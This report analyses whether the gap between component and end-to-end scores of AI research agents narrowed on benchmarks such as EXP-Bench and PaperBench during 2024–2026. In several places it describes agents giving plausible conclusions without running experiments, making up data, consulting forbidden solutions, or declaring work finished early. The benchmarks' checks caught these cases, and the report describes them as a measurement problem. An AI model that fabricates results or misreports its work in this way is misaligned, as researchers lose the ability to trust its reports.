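# Component scores and end-to-end scores of AI agents on machine learning research benchmarks, 2024–2026: has the gap narrowed?

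## What are component and end-to-end scores, and what would count as a narrowing gap?

A machine learning research benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with fixed grading rules, for testing how much of a machine learning researcher's work an AI system can do on its own. Some benchmarks grade a single stage of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment, and produce a component score. Others give credit only when the system completes the whole task and reaches its final result, and produce an end-to-end score. The gap is the difference between the two scores for the same model on the same tasks. AI systems have long earned much higher component scores than end-to-end scores. The gap matters for forecasting when AI systems will do research unaided, because a forecaster who looks only at code writing will expect that sooner than one who looks at finished experiments.

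The systems under test are agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line, reading the output of one action before choosing the next. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) adopts an older computer science definition of an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment to achieve its design objectives, and adds that a research agent acts by generating and executing code. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into commands, feeds the results back, supplies memory and instructions, and controls when the run stops. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate published papers, used a simple scaffold. It gives the model a command line, a way to run Python, a web browser and a file reader, and keeps the loop going until the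 model ends the run or time runs out.

### One experiment, stage by stage

Suppose a research group is forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. Its method includes a correction, called a frequency prior, for how often the model forgets each example in general. The group wants to know whether this correction improves the forecasts.

In the design stage, the group decides to compare the method with and without the prior on the same models and datasets, using the F1 score. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the method finds.) Then someone writes the code for the version without the prior. In the execution stage, the group installs the software, runs the code on every combination of model and dataset, fixes what breaks and obtains the F1 scores. In the interpretation stage, it draws a conclusion from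 those scores, for instance that the forecasts get worse without the prior in every setting.

An agent doing this experiment could earn a component score at each stage. A grader can check the design against a list of necessary comparisons, read the code, look in the logs for evidence that the runs finished, and compare the conclusion with the published one. The end-to-end score is a single score for whether the agent reached the right result through experiments it actually ran. If an agent has a sound plan and correct code but its run crashes because a library is missing, it gets two good component scores and an end-to-end score of zero.

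*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this division to score agents on 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code repository, without the scripts that would reveal the answer. The design score is the proportion of design criteria the agent met, and the implementation score is the proportion of required code components it supplied. The conclusion is scored for correctness, and a separate program tests execution by running the agent's code in a clean copy of the environment. The whole task counts as a success only if the design, implementation and conclusion are all fully correct, and the strictest version also requires the code to run. *EXP-Bench* combines the scores because an agent can write a plausible conclusion without a valid experiment, and a mock implementation can run without errors, so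 the conclusion or execution score alone may credit an agent that did not do the work.

Component scores also differ in what the agent starts from. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-stage research project in two ways. In "stagewise" runs, the agent begins each stage with the published paper's outputs for all earlier stages. In end-to-end runs, it builds on its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes. Both kinds of run give a score for individual stages such as execution, but a low execution score in an end-to-end run may come from a bad plan several stages earlier. Stagewise runs remove that cause, so their success rates are the appropriate ones to multiply together when predicting end-to-end success.

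### Rubrics, all-or-nothing scores and judges

Many research tasks are too large for a single yes-or-no mark to be informative, so benchmark designers often use a rubric score, the weighted share of many small pass-or-fail criteria that a submission meets. Starace and colleagues wrote rubrics for 20 machine learning papers with the help of the papers' original authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in all. Each rubric is a tree whose leaves are the individual criteria. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the root's score is the score for the paper.

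The rubrics have three types of leaf, shown here for the frequency-prior experiment. A code leaf passes if the source code appears to implement a requirement correctly, such as generating a model's predictions and grading them to build the datasets. An execution leaf passes if the code for the version without the prior has run on every configuration and recorded the F1 scores. A result leaf passes if the recorded average F1 is lower without the prior in every setup. Before grading, Starace and colleagues run the submission on a fresh machine, which helps to separate real results from numbers that an agent has written into its files.

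PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and doesn't run the code, so its score is purely a component score. The full PaperBench score averages over all the leaves, so it mixes credit for components with credit for finished results. Correct code that never ran still earns the weight of its code leaves, and only the result leaves depend on carrying the work through to the end.

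An all-or-nothing score is stricter, because it counts only the share of tasks on which the submission meets every required criterion. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports both a partial-credit score and an all-or-nothing score for the same runs. In one task, which was to repair a training run, two attempts got training going again. One met all 20 items on the checklist. The other met 16, because it had altered the handling of coordinates, the labels and the losses that the reference paper required. That attempt scores 80% with partial credit and zero under the all-or-nothing rule. An all-or-nothing score is not necessarily an end-to-end score. Each ARE-bench task is a single request within a longer project, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper, so an agent can satisfy one perfectly without completing a piece of research.

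In preliminary trials, Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours per paper to grade the criteria by hand, so they turned to an LLM judge, a language model that grades submissions. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the rubric, the criterion and the most relevant files from the submission, and returns a pass or a fail. On submissions that people had already graded, OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an F1 of 0.83 against the human grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and cost about $66 per submission. Errors at that rate probably distort an all-or-nothing score more than a rubric score, because one wrong verdict changes the mark for a whole task in the first, while mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in the second.

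### Three yardsticks for the gap

Imagine an earlier model with a component score of 40% and an end-to-end score of 10%, and a later model with 80% and 40%.

| | Component score | End-to-end score | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 0.25 | 6 |
| Later model | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.50 | 6 |

The component score minus the end-to-end score rose from 30 to 40 percentage points, so the gap widened in absolute terms. It narrowed in relative terms, because the ratio of the end-to-end score to the component score rose from 0.25 to 0.5, where 1 would mean no gap.

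The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). For the earlier model, the component odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the end-to-end odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, a ratio of six. For the later model, the odds are 4 and 0.67, again a ratio of six. Both kinds of odds grew sixfold between the models, so by this measure the gap did not change. Whether the gap narrowed therefore depends on the measure chosen.

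Whether to use the difference, the ratio or the odds ratio depends on what one wants to know. Suppose that both scores are simple pass rates and that no agent can complete the task without getting the component right. A difference of 40 points then means that the agent got the component right but failed the whole task in 40 of every 100 tasks, which is roughly the share left for a person to fix. Under the same assumptions, the ratio is the chance that an agent that gets the component right also finishes the task, which is one in four for the earlier model and one in two for the later one. The odds ratio is useful for comparing rates of improvement at different points on the scale, because scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. Moving from 90% to 95% adds only five points but roughly doubles the odds, from 9 to 19. These interpretations hold only loosely for rubric scores, because a weighted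 share of criteria is not the probability of any one event.

Each measure can also mislead. The difference is small whenever both scores are close to zero, so very weak models seem to have almost no gap. It also shrinks if the component score reaches saturation, the point near the maximum where a benchmark no longer separates models, while the end-to-end score keeps rising. The ratio and the odds ratio are unstable when end-to-end scores are very low. On an end-to-end benchmark with 20 tasks, finishing two tasks instead of one doubles a model's ratio if its component score is unchanged. If the model finishes none, the odds ratio has no finite value.

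Sometimes a gap narrows by every measure, and the narrowing is then hard to dispute. If a component score rose from 90% to 95% while the end-to-end score rose from 60% to 80%, the difference would fall from 30 points to 15, the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.84, and the odds ratio would fall from 6 to 4.75.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All of this assumes that the two models faced the same test. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for end-to-end evaluations to state their starting resources, required stages and success criteria. A comparison across model generations must also hold these constant, along with the tasks, scaffold, time and token budget, and grader.

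The most obvious requirement is that both scores come from the same fixed tasks. However, Starace and colleagues point out that the original code for almost all the papers in their benchmark is online, so later models may have learned solutions during training. Higher scores on old tasks can then partly reflect memory.

The scaffold matters because it affects models differently. When Starace and colleagues replaced their plain scaffold with one that prevents the model from stopping early and prompts it to work piece by piece, OpenAI's o1 improved and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse, which reversed their ranking. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real research repositories, likewise found that structured search greatly helped GPT-5 in some fields where it had done badly with another scaffold. Giving every model the same scaffold is therefore not neutral, since its prompts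 may suit one developer's models. Letting each model use its best scaffold is a defensible alternative, but the scores then reflect progress in both models and scaffolds.

Running experiments takes longer than writing their code, so a tight time limit is likely to lower end-to-end scores more than code scores, and a longer limit could narrow the gap with no change in the model. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours per paper in their main experiment, while Kon and colleagues allowed 40 minutes per task. *FML-bench* (2026) is a good example of a controlled comparison. Its agents all use the same software for editing code and running experiments, they differ only in search strategy, and each run of the task's validation command counts as one step of the budget. Thinking between runs doesn't count towards that budget, so a comparison of models would need a token limit as well. The model's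 name alone doesn't show how much thinking was allowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Claude Opus 4.6 under settings that range from no extended thinking to 120,000 tokens of it and beyond.

The choice of judge can change a score even when the submissions stay the same. In tests by Starace and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of only 0.59 against human grades, far below o3-mini. To avoid relying on one judge, Jiang and colleagues score every run twice, once with a model from Anthropic and once with a model from OpenAI.

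### The model generations

A model generation is the group of leading models from roughly the same half-year. Dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, those for July and September 2026 from Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), and those for November from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

- First half of 2024: GPT-4o from OpenAI (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic (June).
- Second half of 2024: o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering (September); an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October); o1 (December).
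- First half of 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (January), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind (March), o3 and o4-mini (April), Claude Opus 4 (May).
- Second half of 2025: GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (November), GPT-5.2 (December).
- First half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Fable 5 (June).
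- Second half of 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra (November).

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) cites a general index of model capability on which Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in mid-November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" refers to two different models, and PaperBench uses the October 2024 version.

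## Why do moderate component scores give near-zero end-to-end scores, and what should happen as models improve?

EXP-Bench (Kon et al., May 2025) provides the clearest early measurement of the gap. Component scores on its 461 tasks reached 20–35%, but the best agent produced complete experiments with working code on only 0.5% of tasks. Most of this drop follows from multiplying the success rates of the stages, and would occur even if agents had no separate difficulty putting the stages together. An agent that gets each of several stages right about a third of the time will rarely get all of them right in the same experiment.

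### How EXP-Bench grades each stage

The tasks come from papers presented at the NeurIPS and ICLR machine learning conferences in 2024. For each task, Kon and colleagues used an AI-assisted process to extract a reference solution from the paper and its code. Each solution consists of the experiment's variables, the steps the code must carry out, and a conclusion. Together, the solutions contain 12,737 items that a grader can check separately.

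The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the design against the list of variables the experiment should change, measure and hold constant, and checks the implementation against the list of steps. The design and implementation scores are percentages, while conclusion and execution are each marked pass or fail on a given task. The judge also checks the agent's logs for signs of cheating, such as opening the original paper or making up data instead of running the experiment.

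The two top-ranked agents used OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. One ran on o3-mini (January 2025) and the other on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

| | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design (D) | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation (I) | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Execution (E) | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion (C) | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| D, I and C all fully correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
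| D, I and C all fully correct, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than o3-mini on implementation and execution, but its end-to-end score was no higher. Because running experiments is slow, Kon and colleagues tested execution on only 420 tasks for o3-mini and 235 for Claude. The end-to-end scores in the bottom row correspond to about two successes for o3-mini and one for Claude. These results show that end-to-end success was rare in early 2025, but there are too few successes to rank the two models. o3-mini was also the judge, and may have favoured its own work.

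### Which errors were most common

Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations about errors and sorted them into 361 types. The most common, with a prevalence of 39.7%, was an implementation that lacked an essential component. Some agents, for example, left out required training techniques such as label smoothing. In the execution stage, 29.4% involved missing or misconfigured software, including standard libraries such as PyTorch, and 23.8% involved faulty scripts and files. Missing or underdeveloped conclusions accounted for 26.2%, and wrong interpretations of the results for 19.7%. Design errors were less common. The main one, at 16.1%, was an incomplete or misclassified set of variables, and unnecessary procedures accounted for another 7.6%.

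These percentages add up to well over 100%, so they are not shares of a single total. They show that serious errors were common at every stage, but not which stage prevented the most successes.

OpenHands agents often gave a plausible answer without running any experiments, and still earned high component scores for design and implementation.

### The product model

To succeed, an agent must design the experiment correctly, implement that design, run the code and draw the right conclusion. Probability theory gives an exact formula for the chance that it does all four:

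P(success) = P(D) × P(I given D) × P(E given D and I) × P(C given D, I and E)

Each factor after the first is a conditional rate, meaning that stage's success rate among runs in which all earlier stages succeeded. Benchmarks rarely report conditional rates, and the product model replaces them with each stage's overall success rate. This assumes the stages are independent, meaning success at one makes success at the others neither more nor less likely.

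D × I × C is 0.78% for o3-mini (0.184 × 0.203 × 0.210) and 0.75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.160 × 0.350 × 0.134), compared with observed rates of 1.4% and 0.7%. On 461 tasks, the product model predicts between three and four successes for each agent, and the actual numbers were about six and three. If the expected number were 3.6, six or more successes would occur by chance about one time in six, so neither result clearly contradicts the model. Adding execution lowers the predictions to 0.12% and 0.25%, compared with observed rates of 0.5% and 0.4%, but those observed rates come from the two successes and one success mentioned above.

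Considering only implementation and execution gives more successes to test against. The product I × E predicts that 3.0% of o3-mini's implementations and 11.6% of Claude's would be both appropriate for the task and executable. The observed rates were 2.9% and 14.9% (Kon et al.). The prediction is less accurate for Amazon's Nova Pro in the same scaffold, at 5.2% compared with an observed rate of zero, although Nova Pro was tested on only 56 tasks.

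All of these checks are rough because the design and implementation scores are average shares of criteria met, while the formula requires the share of tasks on which a stage is fully correct. An agent that meets half the design criteria on every task has a design score of 50% but no correct designs. The share of fully correct designs can never be higher than the average share of criteria met and is usually lower, so the true product for o3-mini is probably well below 0.78%. The apparent agreement may come partly from two errors that cancel out, since partial credit makes the prediction too high and ignoring how successes cluster on easier tasks makes it too low.

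Another problem with the execution figures is that they cover only a subset of tasks. On reinforcement learning tasks, Claude got the design, implementation and conclusion right 2.0% of the time, and got all three right with working code 3.0% of the time. The second figure is higher, even though the standard is stricter, because it is a percentage of fewer tasks.

### What the model predicts for better agents

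Suppose a task has four equally hard stages and an agent succeeds at each with probability s. The product model then gives an end-to-end score of s⁴. The table shows this score for three values of s, along with the three measures of the gap from the previous section.

| Score at each stage | End-to-end score | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 29 points | 0.03 | 52 |
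| 60% | 13% | 47 points | 0.22 | 10 |
| 90% | 66% | 24 points | 0.73 | 4.7 |

When each stage improves from 30% to 60%, the component score doubles and the end-to-end score grows sixteenfold. The difference between them still widens, from 29 to 47 points, because the end-to-end score started so close to zero. It then shrinks to 24 points as the stages improve from 60% to 90%. The difference peaks when each stage is at about 63%, where the slope of s⁴, which is 4s³, equals one. Above that level, one more point at every stage adds more than a point to the end-to-end score. The difference on a benchmark could therefore grow for several model generations and then fall, even if agents improved steadily.

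The gap narrows throughout when measured by the ratio or the odds ratio. Multiplying stage scores would therefore be enough to produce end-to-end scores that start rising late and then rise faster than component scores. If agents had also gained a new ability to see a research project through to the end, such as noticing their own earlier mistakes, their end-to-end scores would be higher than the product of their stage scores.

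In the table, all four stages improve together. If implementation alone rose from 30% to 90% and the other three stages stayed at 30%, the end-to-end score would rise only from 0.8% to 2.4%.

Longer tasks need even more reliable stages. With ten stages at 90%, the end-to-end score is 35%, and an agent needs about 93% at each stage to finish half of its tasks. Large gaps can persist even when component scores are high. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building web interfaces rather than research, five models averaged 87.7% on task scores but only 51.5% on whole applications. Five independent stages at 87.7% would give almost the same result, 52%.

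### Evidence from later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of EXP-Bench with 2026 models. The version of the paper that Kon and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 still gives component scores of 20–35% and an end-to-end score of 0.5%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) lists AI research experiments and, for EXP-Bench, also refers only to the 2025 paper. We therefore can't tell from EXP-Bench whether the gap has narrowed.

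The closest substitute is AstaBench, a set of 11 benchmarks for scientific research agents. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) uses the product model to explain why its agents almost never completed an experiment. If an experiment has about ten steps and an agent completes each with probability 70%, it will complete the whole experiment about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The highest observed rate was 5%. Unlike EXP-Bench, AstaBench has had new results since, including a round Ai2 announced in April 2026 (*AstaBench update*).

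Li, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) provide the most useful test of the product model on a 2026 system in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. They ran their own research system, Qiushi Engine, with a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on the 40 test tasks of AstaBench's harder end-to-end benchmark. Each task specifies a hypothesis, the conditions to compare and the measurements to take. The agent must build and run the experiment and write a report. A language model grades the work on a list of yes-or-no items, 12.7 per task on average, and is supposed to pass an item only if the report, code and output files support one another.

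Qiushi Engine met 416 of the 507 items (82.1%) and met every item on four of the 40 tasks (10%). The product model predicts 0.821^12.7, or 8.2%, which is about three tasks. The spread of task scores also fits the model, since independent items would give a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and the actual figure is 12. So a system with a 2026 model completed about as many tasks as its average item score would suggest.

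Li and colleagues report that the best earlier result on this benchmark was 3% of tasks completed in full, with average step completion of about 70%. With Qiushi Engine, the difference between the step score and the full-task score grew from roughly 67 to 72 points, while the ratio of full-task score to step score rose from about 0.04 to 0.12. The product model predicts that both will rise while agents are still far from finishing most tasks. However, the comparison is weak evidence about models because the scaffold also changed, the system's developers ran the test themselves, and a rise from 3% to 10% on 40 tasks means about three more successes.

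### Where the product model breaks down

Some tasks are harder than others at every stage, so an agent's successes cluster on the easier tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four stages 90% of the time on the easy half of a benchmark and 30% of the time on the hard half. Its component scores are all 60%, so the product model predicts an end-to-end score of 13%. The actual score is the average of 66% and 0.8%, or 33%. The agent scores 20 points above the prediction without any special ability to connect the stages.

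Repeated attempts at the same task show how strong this clustering can be. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step work with software tools, Kimi K3 succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would succeed in all three attempts on 40% of tasks, but it did so on 58.8%. An end-to-end score above the product of the stage success rates therefore doesn't establish a new ability. A better test would be to run each task several times, multiply the stage success rates within that task, and then average the products over the benchmark. In the example with easy and hard halves, this calculation gives the correct 33%, so a higher score would need another explanation.

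One such explanation is that agents repair their earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent initially succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time, but later notices and fixes half of its failures. Its success rate at each stage rises to 80%, and its end-to-end score rises from 13% to 41%. If graders score the finished work, the component scores already include the repairs, and the product model can still hold. But if the component scores come from separate tests of single stages, where the agent never sees the later consequences of its mistakes, the end-to-end score will exceed their product.

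Li and colleagues counted 184 repair steps in Qiushi Engine's records across the 40 tasks. On one task, the system took 25 of these steps and eventually met all 16 criteria. But lower-scoring tasks had more repair and checking on average, probably because more had gone wrong, so the number of repairs does not measure how much they helped.

An early error can also cause later ones. In one of Qiushi Engine's tasks, the system failed to obtain a dataset and also lost the items for significance testing and cross-validation. Such cascades lower the average item score, but they concentrate the failures in a few tasks, so the share of perfect tasks can be higher than the product model predicts.

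Uneven stages have the opposite effect, because an average hides the weakest requirement. Qiushi Engine most often fell short on statistical support and repeated runs, missing items on 16 of the 40 tasks. Those tasks could not be perfect however well the system did everything else, so its full-task score could not exceed 60%.

A stage's success rate also depends on the output of earlier stages. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compared how often the same research ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran successfully when different models executed them. For ideas about GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, the rate was 84% when Claude executed them and 42% when GPT-5 did. For ideas about training a small language model, the rates were 90% and 78%. GPT-5 may have been worse at this kind of programming, or it may have understood another model's ideas less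 well. In either case, multiplying Claude's planning score by an execution score from a different combination of plan and model would give the wrong end-to-end score.

Finally, a list of stages may be incomplete. The product D × I × C, for example, has no separate term for EXP-Bench's cheating check. When Kon and colleagues applied their criteria one after another, the average score was 20.6% after the cheating check alone, 3.7% after adding design and conclusion, 0.4% after adding implementation, and 0.2% after adding execution.

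EXP-Bench also supplies the research question and an outline of the method, so its scores don't measure the work of finding either. ResearchGym (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark built from five published papers, includes some of that work. It gives the agent each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baseline methods but withholds the paper's proposed method, so the agent has to come up with its own idea and test it. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the baselines in one of 15 attempts.

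## Has replicating whole papers caught up with writing their code?

Agents now write most of the code that PaperBench asks for, but it is unknown whether they have improved as much at replicating whole papers. On Code-Dev, the variant that grades code without running it, the top score rose from 43.4% in April 2025 to 93.0% in August 2026. No one appears to have published a full score on all 20 papers since the original results, where the best score was 26.0%. The few later full scores cover only small subsets of the papers, and the test conditions differ too much for a fair comparison.

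### What the full score measured in 2025

PaperBench's 8,316 criteria consist of 3,674 code leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and 566 result leaves. Replication means matching a paper's results, so Starace and colleagues could have graded only the result leaves, but they added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The counts are a poor guide to how much each type affects the overall score, because the rubrics weight each leaf relative to its neighbours and every paper counts equally. One paper, on neural networks for solving physics equations, supplies 1,815 of the execution leaves.

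An agent gets no credit for execution or results, however good its code is, unless it submits a script that carries out the whole replication from scratch. Starace and colleagues allowed each script up to 12 hours on one GPU. The agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, so few of them can have attempted experiments close to the papers' scale.

The PaperBench appendix breaks the scores down by type. BasicAgent is the plain scaffold, and IterativeAgent is the one that keeps the model from stopping early.

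| | Code | Execution | Results | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
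| Humans, best of three attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Agents in early 2025 matched almost none of the papers' results. Starace and colleagues concluded that the models were good at writing a lot of code but not at integrating it, testing it and getting it to run. In the logs, they found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, writing that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

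The full score can rise substantially even when an agent matches no more results. With IterativeAgent instead of BasicAgent, o1's full score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Its code score more than doubled, but its execution score did not improve and its result score stayed at zero. In BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher full score than o1 despite earning less credit for execution.

This happens because code leaves carry more than half of the total weight. GPT-4o earned almost nothing for execution or results, so nearly all of its 4.1% came from the 7.7% of code criteria it met. Dividing 4.1 by 7.7 gives the code leaves a weight of about 53%. The same calculation for o1 in IterativeAgent gives 56%, which is slightly too high because o1 also earned some credit for execution. An agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would get a full PaperBench score of roughly 55%. The result score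 is the closest PaperBench comes to an end-to-end score, but an agent can still earn partial credit by matching only some of a paper's results.

### How people did on the same task

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Participants were assigned the papers they felt most confident about replicating, and the researchers collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to four weeks in total.

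On the three papers that humans worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its full score across all 20 papers by less than two percentage points.

The humans also had a large gap. They met 72.4% of the code criteria and 8.9% of the result criteria, a difference of 63.5 points, compared with 41 points for o1 with 36 hours. The ratio of result score to code score was 0.12 for the humans and 0.03 for o1. The humans, who performed better, therefore had a wider gap in points but a narrower one as a ratio, as the product model predicts for anyone still far from finishing most of the work. The comparison is loose because o1's breakdown covers all 20 papers and the humans' covers three. But it suggests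 that part of the gap comes from the task itself, since two days and one GPU are not enough for a skilled person to reproduce most of a paper's results.

### Code scores since 2025

Most of the later scores are for Code-Dev, probably because it is cheaper. Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 for 12 hours on each of the 20 papers would cost $8,000 before grading. Code-Dev needs no GPU and cuts grading costs by about 85%, and they expected its runs to take half as long.

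Qwen, a Chinese model developer, reported the 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. It labels the benchmark "PaperBench" in its results table and says only in a footnote that the scores are for Code-Dev. A reader who missed the footnote might compare 93.0% with the humans' 41.4%, which is a score on the full benchmark. Qwen used BasicAgent, averaged three runs of up to 12 hours each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the code. Under the same settings, it reported 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8% for its own previous model, Qwen3.7-Max.

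These scores can be compared with the 2025 ones, with some care. The code column in the table above is a reasonable substitute for Code-Dev, because o1 scored almost the same on the code leaves in full runs (43.3%) as it did separately on Code-Dev (43.4%). With BasicAgent and a 12-hour limit, the code scores of Anthropic's models rose from 35.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to 88.8% for Fable 5 (June 2026). OpenAI's rose from 19.5% for o1 (December 2024) to 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Some of OpenAI's gain may come from models no longer stopping early, since o1 gained 24 points on code when the scaffold made it keep working.

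Scores from other scaffolds are harder to compare with this series. Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists o3-mini at 48.5% on Code-Dev with the AutoReproduce scaffold. The same model met 5.1% of the code criteria with BasicAgent and 16.4% with IterativeAgent. The judges may have differed, but most of that range probably comes from the scaffold. Wizwand also lists a Claude Sonnet model, without its version number, at 51.1% with the PaperCoder scaffold and 64.1% with HiRAS in April 2026. A 13-point rise from one model to another would therefore be weak evidence that the second model is better if their scaffolds differed.

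The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which reported the figure itself. LLM Stats doesn't specify which variant of the benchmark the score is for. It is probably Code-Dev, because the score is close to Qwen3.7-Max's on Code-Dev and far above any published score on the full benchmark.

### How far to trust a code score of 93%

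The judge is least reliable on the criteria that Code-Dev uses. To test possible judges, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand. Against those grades, o3-mini scored an F1 of 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves, where random guessing would get 0.45. Comparing a recorded number with a published one is probably easier than finding a fault in code by reading it.

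Qwen's judge is a newer and presumably better model, but Qwen doesn't report how the judge's grades compare with human grades. If Opus 4.6 is more lenient than o3-mini, some of the rise since 2025 comes from the change of judge. Only 7% of the marks on Code-Dev are left to gain, so judging errors could also account for much of the difference between Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max.

Another risk is that agents copied the answers. PaperBench's rules forbid agents from consulting the authors' code or other replications online. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden sites and set the scores of 10 of 646 runs to zero. Qwen's notes on PaperBench mention no such check. Later models may also have memorized the papers' code during training.

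None of this makes it likely that the whole rise is an artefact. Qwen graded all five models the same way, and their scores still ranged from 64.8% to 93.0%. Even if Qwen scored them 10 or 15 points too high, the best models would still be ahead of the humans' 72.4% on code, though the humans worked on only three of the papers.

### Full scores since 2025

OpenAI has used PaperBench in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its version, PaperBench-10, contains the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of external data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) charts the scores and reports that GPT-5.2-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, setting a new high among OpenAI's models. The models had one attempt per paper, with the highest reasoning setting and no web browsing.

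The series shows that successive models improved on the same papers, but not how much of the improvement came from running experiments. OpenAI describes PaperBench as a test of whole replications, including running the experiments, but doesn't specify which types of leaf it graded. Even if it graded all of them, better code alone could have raised the score. The series may also have ended, because OpenAI replaced its older research tests in July 2026.

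The only full scores from late 2026 come from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks them to. Three of its 222 tasks are PaperBench papers. Each agent attempted each paper three times and was asked to work for a different length of time on each attempt. The requested times ranged from five minutes to 3.3 hours across the papers. The submissions' scripts could then run for up to four hours on an H100, a much faster GPU than the one Starace and colleagues used.

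GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 31.8%. All nine of Sol's runs received a grade, but only seven of Fable's and four of Astra's did, so the averages don't rank the models reliably.

The table puts the main results together.

| Reported | Model | Score | Variant and papers | Scaffold | Judge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | Full, 20 | BasicAgent | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
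| Apr 2025 | o1 | 24.4% | Full, 20 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
| Apr 2025 | o1 | 43.4% | Code-Dev, 20 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI's highest so far | PaperBench-10; leaf types not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Undated | Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | Probably Code-Dev | Not stated | Not stated | Moonshot AI, via LLM Stats |
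| Apr 2026 | Claude Sonnet (version not stated) | 64.1% | Code-Dev | HiRAS | Not stated | Wizwand |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Code-Dev | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Code-Dev | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
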